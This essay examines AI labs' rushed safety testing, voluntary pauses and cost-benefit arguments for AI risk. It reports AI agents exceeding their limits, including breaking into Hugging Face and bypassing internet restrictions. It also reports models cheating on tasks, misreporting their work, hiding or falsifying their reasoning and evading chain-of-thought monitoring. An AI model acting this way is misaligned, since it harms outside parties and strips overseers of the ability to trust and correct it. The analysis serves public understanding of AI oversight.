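The pressure continued after the reforms. Stanford psychiatrists and the non-profit Common Sense Media found that GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, was better at recognising mental health problems. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". An attached memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Such a target rewards the kind of behaviour that misled OpenAI in April, though it doesn't prove that the company weakened any safeguard.

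### Shorter tests and late reports

Two weeks before the GPT-4o update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One tester called the change "reckless", a remark repeated in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The model in question was o3, and people involved said testing had become less thorough as OpenAI tried to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The comparison with GPT-4 somewhat exaggerates the cut, because OpenAI also used those six months to make the model safer. The Financial Times relied on unnamed sources, but there were eight of them, so its account doesn't rest on one disgruntled employee.

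A lawsuit makes a similar claim about the original GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who killed himself in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT, allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week to get ahead of Google. They also allege that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death.

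These remain allegations, but they resemble a Washington Post report from July 2024, in which OpenAI employees said the company rushed its tests into a week and sent out invitations to a launch party before testing was finished. OpenAI told the newspaper that the launch had been stressful for its teams but that it had not cut corners. The lawsuit came after that report, so the two may not be independent evidence. The sycophantic update played no part in Raine's death, because OpenAI released it two weeks after he died.

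Outsiders learn about a lab's tests mostly from its model card or system card, a published report on what a model can do and how the lab checked it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later. Google had called the March release experimental, although the public could already use the model. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking a promise made at an international summit in Seoul to be open about its safety testing.

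In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, then published one about six weeks later. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. That may be true, but without a report the public couldn't tell whether xAI had tested the model and not published the results, or had hardly tested it. A report published after a release also gives outside researchers no chance to object before the model is available.

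By 2026, some of the clearest evidence that AI labs were hurrying came from their own reports. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that staff under time pressure had used the model to debug the software that was testing it, and acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its own results this way. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, received an early version less than two weeks before the release and gave no formal assessment. The model's responses so often included remarks that it was probably being tested, Apollo thought it would need many more experiments to learn much.

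By contrast, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra that autumn after deciding that the model fell short of its safety standards, Business Today reported. The company was trying to catch up with Anthropic and preparing to sell shares to the public, so commercial pressure doesn't always override safety concerns. OpenAI's revenue then stalled. The Journal's sources blamed the next model rather than the cancellation, but other labs may still conclude that a gap between successful releases is expensive.

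### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven crew members. The term describes how people in an organisation get used to departures from their own safety standards until they no longer see them as departures.

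Rubber rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was not supposed to damage them. Engineers first found such damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They studied it and decided enough of the ring remained for safety, so the shuttle kept flying. After more damage and more safe landings, they came to treat the damage as normal. On the night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that the rings might fail in the cold. They couldn't prove it from the data they had, and their managers overruled them.

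Vaughan found that the managers mostly followed the rules as they had come to understand them, whereas the usual story is that they knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule. Schedules and budgets mattered because they had shaped the managers' understanding of the rules over several years.

OpenAI's decision in April 2025 resembles the one made the night before the Challenger launch, in that experienced people were uneasy but the numbers didn't support their concerns. The version OpenAI went back to is a better example of normalisation, because the April decision was a single mistake that the company recognised within days. Altman wrote that the "last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and they included this version. OpenAI kept it to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding, so a fault the company had recognised became part of its standard product again until GPT-5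 arrived in August.

Each time a lab releases a model after a week of testing and nothing terrible follows, a week seems more reasonable. But a run of safe releases is poor evidence that a week is enough. If every release carried a 1% chance of disaster, a lab would still have about a 90% chance of getting through ten releases without one. Past releases are also a weak guide to the next model because it will be more capable, just as earlier shuttle flights were a weak guide to Challenger's last launch, which took place in colder weather than any before it.

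The shorter tests also differ from Vaughan's account of NASA in another way, because the tester who called them reckless had not got used to them. If executives understood that shorter tests were worse and chose them anyway to keep up with rivals, they were cutting corners, which Vaughan said NASA's managers had not done. The available reports don't show whether OpenAI's executives did this or had come to see the shorter tests as normal.

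Google's use of the word "experimental" is closer to Vaughan's pattern, because it let the company keep its promise on paper while the public used a model without a safety report. Anthropic's use of Opus 4.6 to repair its own tests is also closer to that pattern. Anthropic disclosed this, which suggests that its staff still saw it as a problem. But disclosure is not much protection, since NASA's engineers also recorded the damage to the rings and discussed it in formal reviews before they approved the next flight.

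The right remedy depends partly on whether people know they are compromising safety. Fines and lawsuits may deter executives who knowingly trade safety for money, but they do less to influence people who sincerely believe their tests are good enough. Those people need a minimum testing period or a threshold that they set before they know the results, and reviewers who haven't spent years getting used to exceptions.

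### Whether short tests can be enough

OpenAI told the Financial Times that its evaluations took less time because automated tests had made them more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Labs also release models in stages, starting with a small group of users, and monitor them afterwards. OpenAI argued in its account of the GPT-4o update that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems its tests miss.

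This is partly right, because a computer can put thousands of dangerous requests to a model overnight, and calendar time is a crude measure of effort. In the example of a fault that has a 2% chance of being found each day, testing ten times as fast would raise the chance of finding it within a week from 13% to 76%. A week of testing would have to run about 26 times as fast to match six months at the ordinary pace.

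But automation mostly speeds up the search for faults that somebody has already thought of. OpenAI could have run its test questions many more times in April 2025 without discovering sycophancy, because none of them tested for it. Repeating tests also does little to help if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Anthropic told investors that this possibility "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

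Staged release works best when a failure is visible and the company can undo it. The GPT-4o update passed the small trial, and its fault became clear only after the full release. OpenAI could then restore the old version in a couple of days. If the model had given someone instructions for making a virus, OpenAI could not have taken them back, and withdrawing the product might not stop an AI system that had copied itself to other computers. Staged release also comes too late for dangers that arise while staff use a model internally.

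Independent assessments give the companies limited support. The research group METR had about three weeks to test o3 before its release. It reported that this was a relatively short time and that it lacked full access to the model's reasoning. It still found o3 cheating on some tasks, so a short test can be useful. But METR warned that testing before release was not enough by itself to manage the risk.

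The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, graded seven companies in its summer 2025 *AI Safety Index*. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive testing for dangers such as biological weapons, and the best overall grade was Anthropic's C+. The institute's views may have made its graders strict, but the labs most criticised for hurried tests were also the ones that published enough about their tests for outsiders to criticise.

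## Companies holding back voluntarily

A lab can hold back when it dislikes a test result or doubts the test, even if no law requires it to. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so several times in 2026, but they gave up very different things. A company that cancels a launch may still be training a stronger model.

### What a company can hold back

A company can withhold a finished model from customers, which prevents them from misusing it. But staff can still use the model, thieves can still try to copy its weights, and the model can still help build its successor. Mills (2026) points out in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that the models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased.

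A company can take the milder step of limiting access, either by offering a model only to chosen customers or by switching off some of its abilities for everyone else. In September 2026 OpenAI limited the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers, according to Axios. Limiting access reduces the number of people who could misuse a model, as long as the company chooses those users well and the safeguards hold for everyone else. It does not reduce the dangers inside the company.

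Pausing training delays the development of stronger models, but the company's existing models stay in use. A company may also pause only pretraining and continue reinforcement learning or small experiments. If it buys chips and collects ideas during the pause, it can make up some of the lost time afterward.

None of these steps slows a rival, but an agreement to slow down would, and *Coordinated Pausing* describes several ways to arrange it. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement to pause together under certain conditions, or have a single auditor test all their models and pause if any model fails. In the strictest version, the law requires both the tests and the pause, so the restraint is no longer voluntary.

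An agreement between companies to slow down may be illegal, though a company can slow down on its own without this problem. American antitrust law forbids competitors to make deals that unreasonably restrict trade, and a joint promise to delay better products could look like one. In June 2026 Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause that outsiders could verify, and Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent it. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need the government's support.

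### Promises to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework in which it promised to pause training more powerful models if it lacked the safeguards the policy required for them. It dropped the promise in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company now relies on published safety plans and risk reports.

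Anthropic argued that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones set the pace, and the careful company loses the chance to do safety research on the strongest models. In Gan's model of three racing labs, one lab that slows down alone achieves only about a quarter of the safety gain that a common rule would achieve.

Critics reply that a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, and that this promise no longer applies then. Amodei's own description of the race supports them. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, Anthropic will seldom have a significant lead, so its policy will seldom require it to pause.

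OpenAI had already added a clause to its safety framework in April 2025 that allows it to loosen its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that loosening them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

The reasoning behind the clause works fairly well for misuse. If a criminal can already get instructions for a weapon from a rival's model, refusing to give him the same instructions prevents little harm. The reasoning works badly for loss of control, because a second system that escapes its developers adds to the danger from the first. If every lab has a similar clause, one careless company that drops its safeguards could also lead the others to gradually lower theirs until they are only slightly above the worst.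 OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether a change meets it.

A law such as California's SB 53 can make a company keep its published promises, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one framework for that law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate document. A company with two documents can put its ambitious promises in the one it is free to rewrite.

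### The attack on Hugging Face and what followed

OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The week's delay is as worrying as the break-in, because a company can't pause in response to an escape it hasn't noticed.

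On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused, for two weeks, reinforcement learning that prepared its latest models for deployment. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). On 3 September it began to release GPT-6 Astra.

In another failure on 20 September, an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites.

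This second pause went much further than the one in August because it also restricted what staff could do with the models, but it lasted less than eight weeks. By 17 November OpenAI had resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). If the isolation holds, it should prevent a repeat of the September failure, but OpenAI had also believed that the July agents were isolated.

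OpenAI wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", which is probably true, although the company gave no figure. The August pause is the better test of what a short pause achieves, and the result is discouraging, since another agent got past OpenAI's controls little more than three weeks after the company ended that pause.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly set-up tests of their hacking abilities. It halted external tests of this kind and paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks, as it described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Halting the tests removed the immediate danger, but a company learns less about a model's hacking abilities when it stops testing them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

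Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as though the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. This is good advice because the companies train their models in similar ways, and Anthropic's own incidents show that the problem wasn't limited to OpenAI.

### One model cancelled and the next released

In late September OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. It said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done. Both faults matter for safety, because an agent that goes beyond its instructions may do something nobody would have approved, and one that misreports its work makes any damage harder to find.

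OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks later. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) states that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, according to the passages that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. That is close to one of the two faults for which OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1. Because OpenAI compared the new model with GPT-6 Astra, the results don't show how much it had improved on GPT-6.1.

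Other results were worse. The new model showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading checks on its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. It was also OpenAI's first released model to reach the company's "High" level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI published all of this and said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet.

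Cancelling GPT-6.1 was a sacrifice for a company that badly needed revenue, but it looks more like a seven-week delay than a decision to wait until such models were clearly safe. By OpenAI's account, the new model's alignment results at best matched those of a model the company was already selling, while the new model was more capable and harder to monitor.

### Models that stay inside the company

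On 24 November Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates spoke to her. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several said that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

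The employees had two main technical worries. The first was that more capable models get better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning. The second was that developers' attempts to catch cheating by reading models' written reasoning may fail, because the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it. If that continues, a lab could train a model to look safe without making it safe.

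These sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than others to talk to a reporter. Two dozen people are enough to show that a serious debate exists, but not to show how many of the companies' thousands of employees share their fears. OpenAI's admission about GPT-6.2 and the chain of thought makes the technical worry more credible.

Some people at the labs would keep the strongest models for internal use and sell only products built with them. This would reduce misuse, but it would not stop a model from deceiving its own developers, and it would leave a few companies with abilities that no one else had. Labs already use unreleased models internally. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. Anthropic's spokesperson agreed that "keeping a model internal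 doesn't make it safe" and said the company's responsibility starts in training.

According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had already held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. The delay is some of the best evidence that a lab will accept a commercial loss for safety, although the estimate of the loss is Amodei's own.

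### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed better alignment and security than the company had at the time. In 2023 it had promised to pause in almost exactly this situation, and although it had withdrawn that promise nine months before the announcement, the delay was in keeping with it.

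*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on stronger models to projects such as alignment. Anthropic also trained sensitive models on isolated computers and fixed more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for part of the delay. Moving the staff may matter more than the six-week delay, because it lasts beyond January.

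Amodei called the delay very substantial for such a close race, but it is smaller relative to how much the company has sped up. METR, which Anthropic had invited to examine its internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, progress that used to take twelve months takes six. A six-week delay raises that to about seven and a half months, which cancels roughly a quarter of the time gained, or less if the smaller projects help the company catch up.

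Tech Trenches objects that no outsider saw the original schedule and that Anthropic alone decides when its work on security and alignment is good enough. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its prospectus on 26 October, so part of the announcement was not new. Still, Tech Trenches accepts that the company did delay something, because investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus.

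Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which suggests that a lab can announce a delay of this size without frightening its shareholders. The rise doesn't show that the delay cost nothing, because investors could already have read about it. The index company MSCI was also adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares.

### Proposals to pace the frontier

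Amodei wants to turn such steps into common rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued for pacing, which means developing AI more slowly than possible so that safety work can keep up. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to reveal much about how stronger ones would go wrong. He compares studying those models for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

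He has a point about alignment research, but he also says that extra time would let society decide how to use AI. Governments could also have used that time in 2023. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier labs asked the American government to support work on the tools needed for pacing.

Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, independent experts who would work inside a lab with roughly the access of an employee. They would check whether the company keeps its commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Banks sometimes have government supervisors on site in a similar role. Labs in democratic countries would then agree, with government help, on safety standards and limits on speed. The democracies would also seek agreements with authoritarian states.

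Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei's admission about the company's own safety reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Both companies have since let some in, but thezvi complains that the evaluators lack the full access the companies promised, partly because the labs want to protect trade secrets. Even limited access can be useful. METR found that Anthropic had doubled its speed, which was awkward for a company calling for a slowdown.

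On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. It also sets no limit on speed, so an auditor might confirm that a lab follows all its controls while the lab trains ever stronger models as fast as it can.

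In his second essay, Amodei proposed five principles for a law: risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and rules for pacing the frontier as a whole. The pacing rules would bar a lab from training or deploying a model above certain capability levels unless the lab had improved its safety and security to match.

The speed limit would make a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and a government agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic has adopted a voluntary 14-day version, with an exception for safety work. Suppose each generation takes 120 days of work. A 14-day wait adds 12% to that, and a 90-day wait adds 75%. If AI then cuts the work to 30 days, a 90-day wait makes each generation take four times as long as it would without one. The rule therefore has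 little effect on slow development and a large effect on runaway acceleration, which is what Amodei wants. Under the 14-day version, a lab could still get through as many as 26 generations a year if the work took almost no time.

OpenAI responded within hours. Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Labs could raise these limits as safety methods improve, but would have to demonstrate safeguards before passing each new level. Progress would be measured partly by perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10. The first level would depend on whether people can still monitor a model. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2, which was better than its predecessor at evading some monitoring.

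Perplexity alone is a doubtful basis for a limit. It mainly measures what a model learns in pretraining, while much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in what they can do as agents. OpenAI would also use other tests, and the limits would depend heavily on how good those tests were.

### Objections to pacing

Brivael Le Pogam, the founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei's rules would protect the leading labs, because they can afford the lawyers and would help write the rules. He also fears the power of the officials who would decide when development may continue. Testing and audits would make it more expensive to become a frontier lab. But the waiting period would hurt the leaders most if it applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own rule does, because companies further behind could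 use the time to catch up.

China is a harder problem. Amodei says American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If American labs waited 90 days in every generation and Chinese labs never waited, the American labs could lose that lead after two to four generations. This is the worst case, because Chinese companies partly follow American ones and may slow down when there is less to copy. Amodei also wants to keep restricting the export of advanced chips to China, which would slow its labs directly.

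Neither government welcomed the September essay. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese side called it a "Cold War playbook". Later that month the two countries agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel could help them respond to an escaped system, but it doesn't require either country to slow down.

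### Holding back without binding rules

The events of 2026 show that AI companies can hold back despite competition. OpenAI cancelled a model when it needed the money, and Anthropic delayed Mythos by months. But in most of these cases, the danger also threatened the company. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. A lab that attacks other companies may face lawsuits, and one whose weights are stolen loses its most valuable asset. It is harder for a company to hold back when customers wouldn't notice the danger and it would mostly hurt other people. The Mythos delay may be the closest example of a company doing so.

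Amodei hopes careful companies will start what he calls a race to the top, in which rivals copy good practices to attract staff and customers. He says that when recruits tell other labs they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those labs become interested in it too. Altman's quick promise to admit evaluators fits this theory. But Amodei admits that the approach works better for a leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. thezvi objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and that it could also set an example from second place.

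Rivals have been readier to copy measures that require small sacrifices than those that require large ones. Embedded evaluators reduce a lab's privacy somewhat but slow it down only a little. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the September essay, but Google released four Gemini 4 models that autumn. When Anthropic delayed its pretraining, OpenAI responded by proposing common standards, without a new delay. It had already paused in September, however, and complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards.

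Evaluators could reduce the problem that complaint describes. A lab that can see its rivals slowing down has less reason to fear falling behind. But if evaluators see a lab speeding up, they can only report it, and no other lab can make it stop. Amodei himself says only a law can ensure widespread compliance.

For now, each company decides when its own pause ends. Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, but it has not published a standard that outsiders could use to judge whether that progress is enough. By then, each further week of delay will also cost it more.

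## Whether imposing the risk can be justified

A lab that will not stop needs a reason why it may endanger people who never agreed to the danger. Lab leaders and their defenders seldom set out the whole case in one place, but put together it runs like this:

1. Advanced AI will bring vast benefits, and delaying it costs lives.
2. Nobody can learn to make AI safe without building it and releasing it.
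3. If careful companies hold back, a less careful company or country will get there first.
4. The risk that remains after tests and safeguards is small enough to accept.

Therefore a careful company may go on building and releasing stronger models.

The first two premises could be true of a technology that is still too dangerous to use. The third makes the fourth easier to defend, because a company whose rivals would go ahead anyway is responsible only for the danger it adds.

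### The benefits and the cost of delay

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, wrote in 2024 that AI could raise the baseline of human wealth and well-being, and that "Just that possibility itself demands that we pursue it", as The Obsolete Newsletter reported. But the possibility of benefit isn't enough by itself to justify pursuing AI, because disaster is also possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom weighs the two possibilities against each other in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). His conclusion surprised many readers because he had done much to make AI risk a serious subject.

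Bostrom compares building superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities) to a dangerous operation on a heart patient, who may die in surgery but will die soon without it. He prefers this to the comparison critics often make, which is Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of the diseases that kill them, as well as ageing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the argument in issue 445 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (2026), which does not mean that he endorses it.

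Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Suppose launching a superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, and otherwise gives people those 1,400 years. The launch raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, that is, if *x* is below 97%. The limit is this high mainly because of the 1,400-year figure. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

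Besides launching now or never, a lab can wait while researchers make the system safer. In Bostrom's basic model, each person has a 2.5% chance of dying in any year before the launch. Suppose a launch today carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, and safety work cuts that risk by a tenth each year. A person has an 80% chance of surviving a launch today. If the lab waits a year, she has a 97.5% chance of living until the launch and an 82% chance of surviving it. Her overall chance is still about 80%, so waiting gains her nothing. If the risk today were 50%, waiting a year would raise her chance from 50% to about 54%, so she should wait.

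The best time to launch in this model is when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*), where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after the launch, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, this threshold is about 19%, and a system that starts with a 50% risk takes about nine years to reach it. Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so he favours building it quickly, then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it widely.

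The model overestimates the deaths caused by a short delay because it assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. That rate fits a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, but most people now alive will die decades from now. The current 170,000 deaths a day come to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. With that figure, the risk needed to make a year's wait worthwhile falls from about 20% to about 7%. A year's delay would lead to at most 62 million deaths, while one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million deaths on average.

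Bostrom also counts only people who are already alive, and leaves future generations to later work. If future people count, a year of ordinary deaths matters much less than extinction, because humanity survives those deaths. The main danger in waiting is then that some other disaster destroys humanity in the meantime. If the chance of that is 0.1% a year and the risk from launching still falls by a tenth each year, a launch should wait until its risk is down to about 1%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* takes this wider view and still finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. According to the same model, selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk, which is worrying if they are the ones deciding.

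Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that most people, he guesses, would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom allows for some caution of this kind, granting that few people would bet their lives on a coin flip that might double their remaining years. When he makes later years count somewhat less, the best waiting times get longer, though usually not by much.

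One of Bostrom's sources gives Häggström some support. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. Bostrom cites this to show that old people value staying alive. But he also expects the old and the sick to gain most from an early launch, partly because it would make their lives better, and most of these patients would give up very little life for better health. The researchers didn't ask about living for extra centuries, so the study doesn't weaken the larger part of his argument.

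All of these benefits come from launching one system that can defeat ageing. Releasing a better coding assistant a month early brings that system at most a month closer, and possibly no closer at all. The argument therefore supports eventually building that system much more strongly than it supports rushing any particular product before it.

### What extra wealth is worth

The labs also promise economic growth, and in *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk that growth could justify. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of losing a year of life is therefore as bad as losing about 6% of a year's consumption. The 10%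 gain from growth is larger, so using the AI is worth the risk at first.

As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them relative to what they can buy, and society should switch the AI off when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, society should run the AI for 40 years, which would raise consumption 55-fold and carry a total extinction risk of one in three. If satisfaction has a ceiling that Americans are already fairly near, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the danger is equivalent to losing 12% of a year's consumption while growth adds only 10%, so society should never switch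 the AI on.

In a second model, the whole risk comes at the moment of adoption. The table gives the highest risk of extinction that would be worth taking. Economists use γ (gamma) for how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, and when γ is above 1, satisfaction has a ceiling.

| γ | Consumption grows 10% a year | Consumption becomes infinite | 10% growth, and the death rate halves |
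|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, infinite wealth justifies an extinction risk of only 7.1% because the model puts a ceiling on how much wealth can improve well-being. An average American's well-being is already 6 on a scale that ends at 7. Infinite wealth would add one point, so people should accept at most a one-in-seven risk of extinction, or about 14%, to get it. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would deliver half the gain anyway, which lowers the limit to 7.1%. The model puts no such ceiling on the benefit of longer life, because a lower death rate and a risk of extinction both change people's chances of being alive.

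Jones finds a γ of 1 unappealing because it would make almost any gamble on infinite wealth worthwhile. If he is right, better products and higher incomes can justify a risk of a few percent at most. Only the hope of much longer lives raises the acceptable risk to near Amodei's 25%, and his figure covers outcomes other than extinction. The case for the labs therefore rests far more on medicine than on the products that earn their revenue. The model also implies that poor people have more reason to gamble than rich people, including the billionaires who run the industry.

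Jones made up the yearly risks to illustrate the trade-off, and he leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and they should set a lower limit on the risk they accept.

In the model in Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), nobody knows at first whether a new technology will lead to a disaster, and each year without one makes it less likely that it will. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the technology will lead to a disaster, which would strike with a probability of about 10% in any year. After ten years without a disaster, the chance has fallen to about 8%, and after twenty to 3%. Industries that have already adopted the technology may be unable to give it up when the disaster comes, so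 society does best to adopt it slowly, starting where the possible damage is smallest, and to speed up once it is fairly sure the technology is safe. Companies adopt it too fast because they bear only part of the damage.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that promises faster growth should often be adopted more slowly, because its power to do damage grows along with its usefulness and a short delay hardly matters when most of the benefits lie far in the future. Bostrom reaches nearly the opposite conclusion because he considers people who die while they wait, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman describe a household that lives forever. Which view is closer to the truth depends on how soon AI would save lives. Delay would do little harm if AI mainly raises output for the next ten years, but great harm if it would cure cancer in three.

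### Learning by building and releasing

OpenAI puts the second premise into practice through what it calls iterative deployment. It releases a series of models, each somewhat stronger than the last, so that the company and the public can find problems and adapt before the next one arrives.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger over time, however little it uses the technology. Gans's *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* instead considers the case where people discover harms only by using AI. Slow adoption then also slows learning, and faster adoption is generally better. For example, nobody can properly measure job losses until employers have the product. The argument is much weaker when society cannot withdraw the technology after finding the harm, as Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial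 intelligence* explains.

So the premise holds best for the harms that matter least here, such as ChatGPT's flattery in 2025. It holds poorly for a virus recipe or an escaped system, and if a disaster killed everyone, no one would be left to learn from it.

The premise also joins building a system with selling it, which a company can separate. Bostrom expects the best safety research to come from studying a powerful system in a closed setting before its wide deployment. During an internal test with no customers involved, OpenAI learned that its agents would attack an outside company. However, Häggström notes that people kept finding new abilities in frontier models for many months after their release. This supports the claim that companies learn from the public, but it also means that they release models without knowing everything the models can do.

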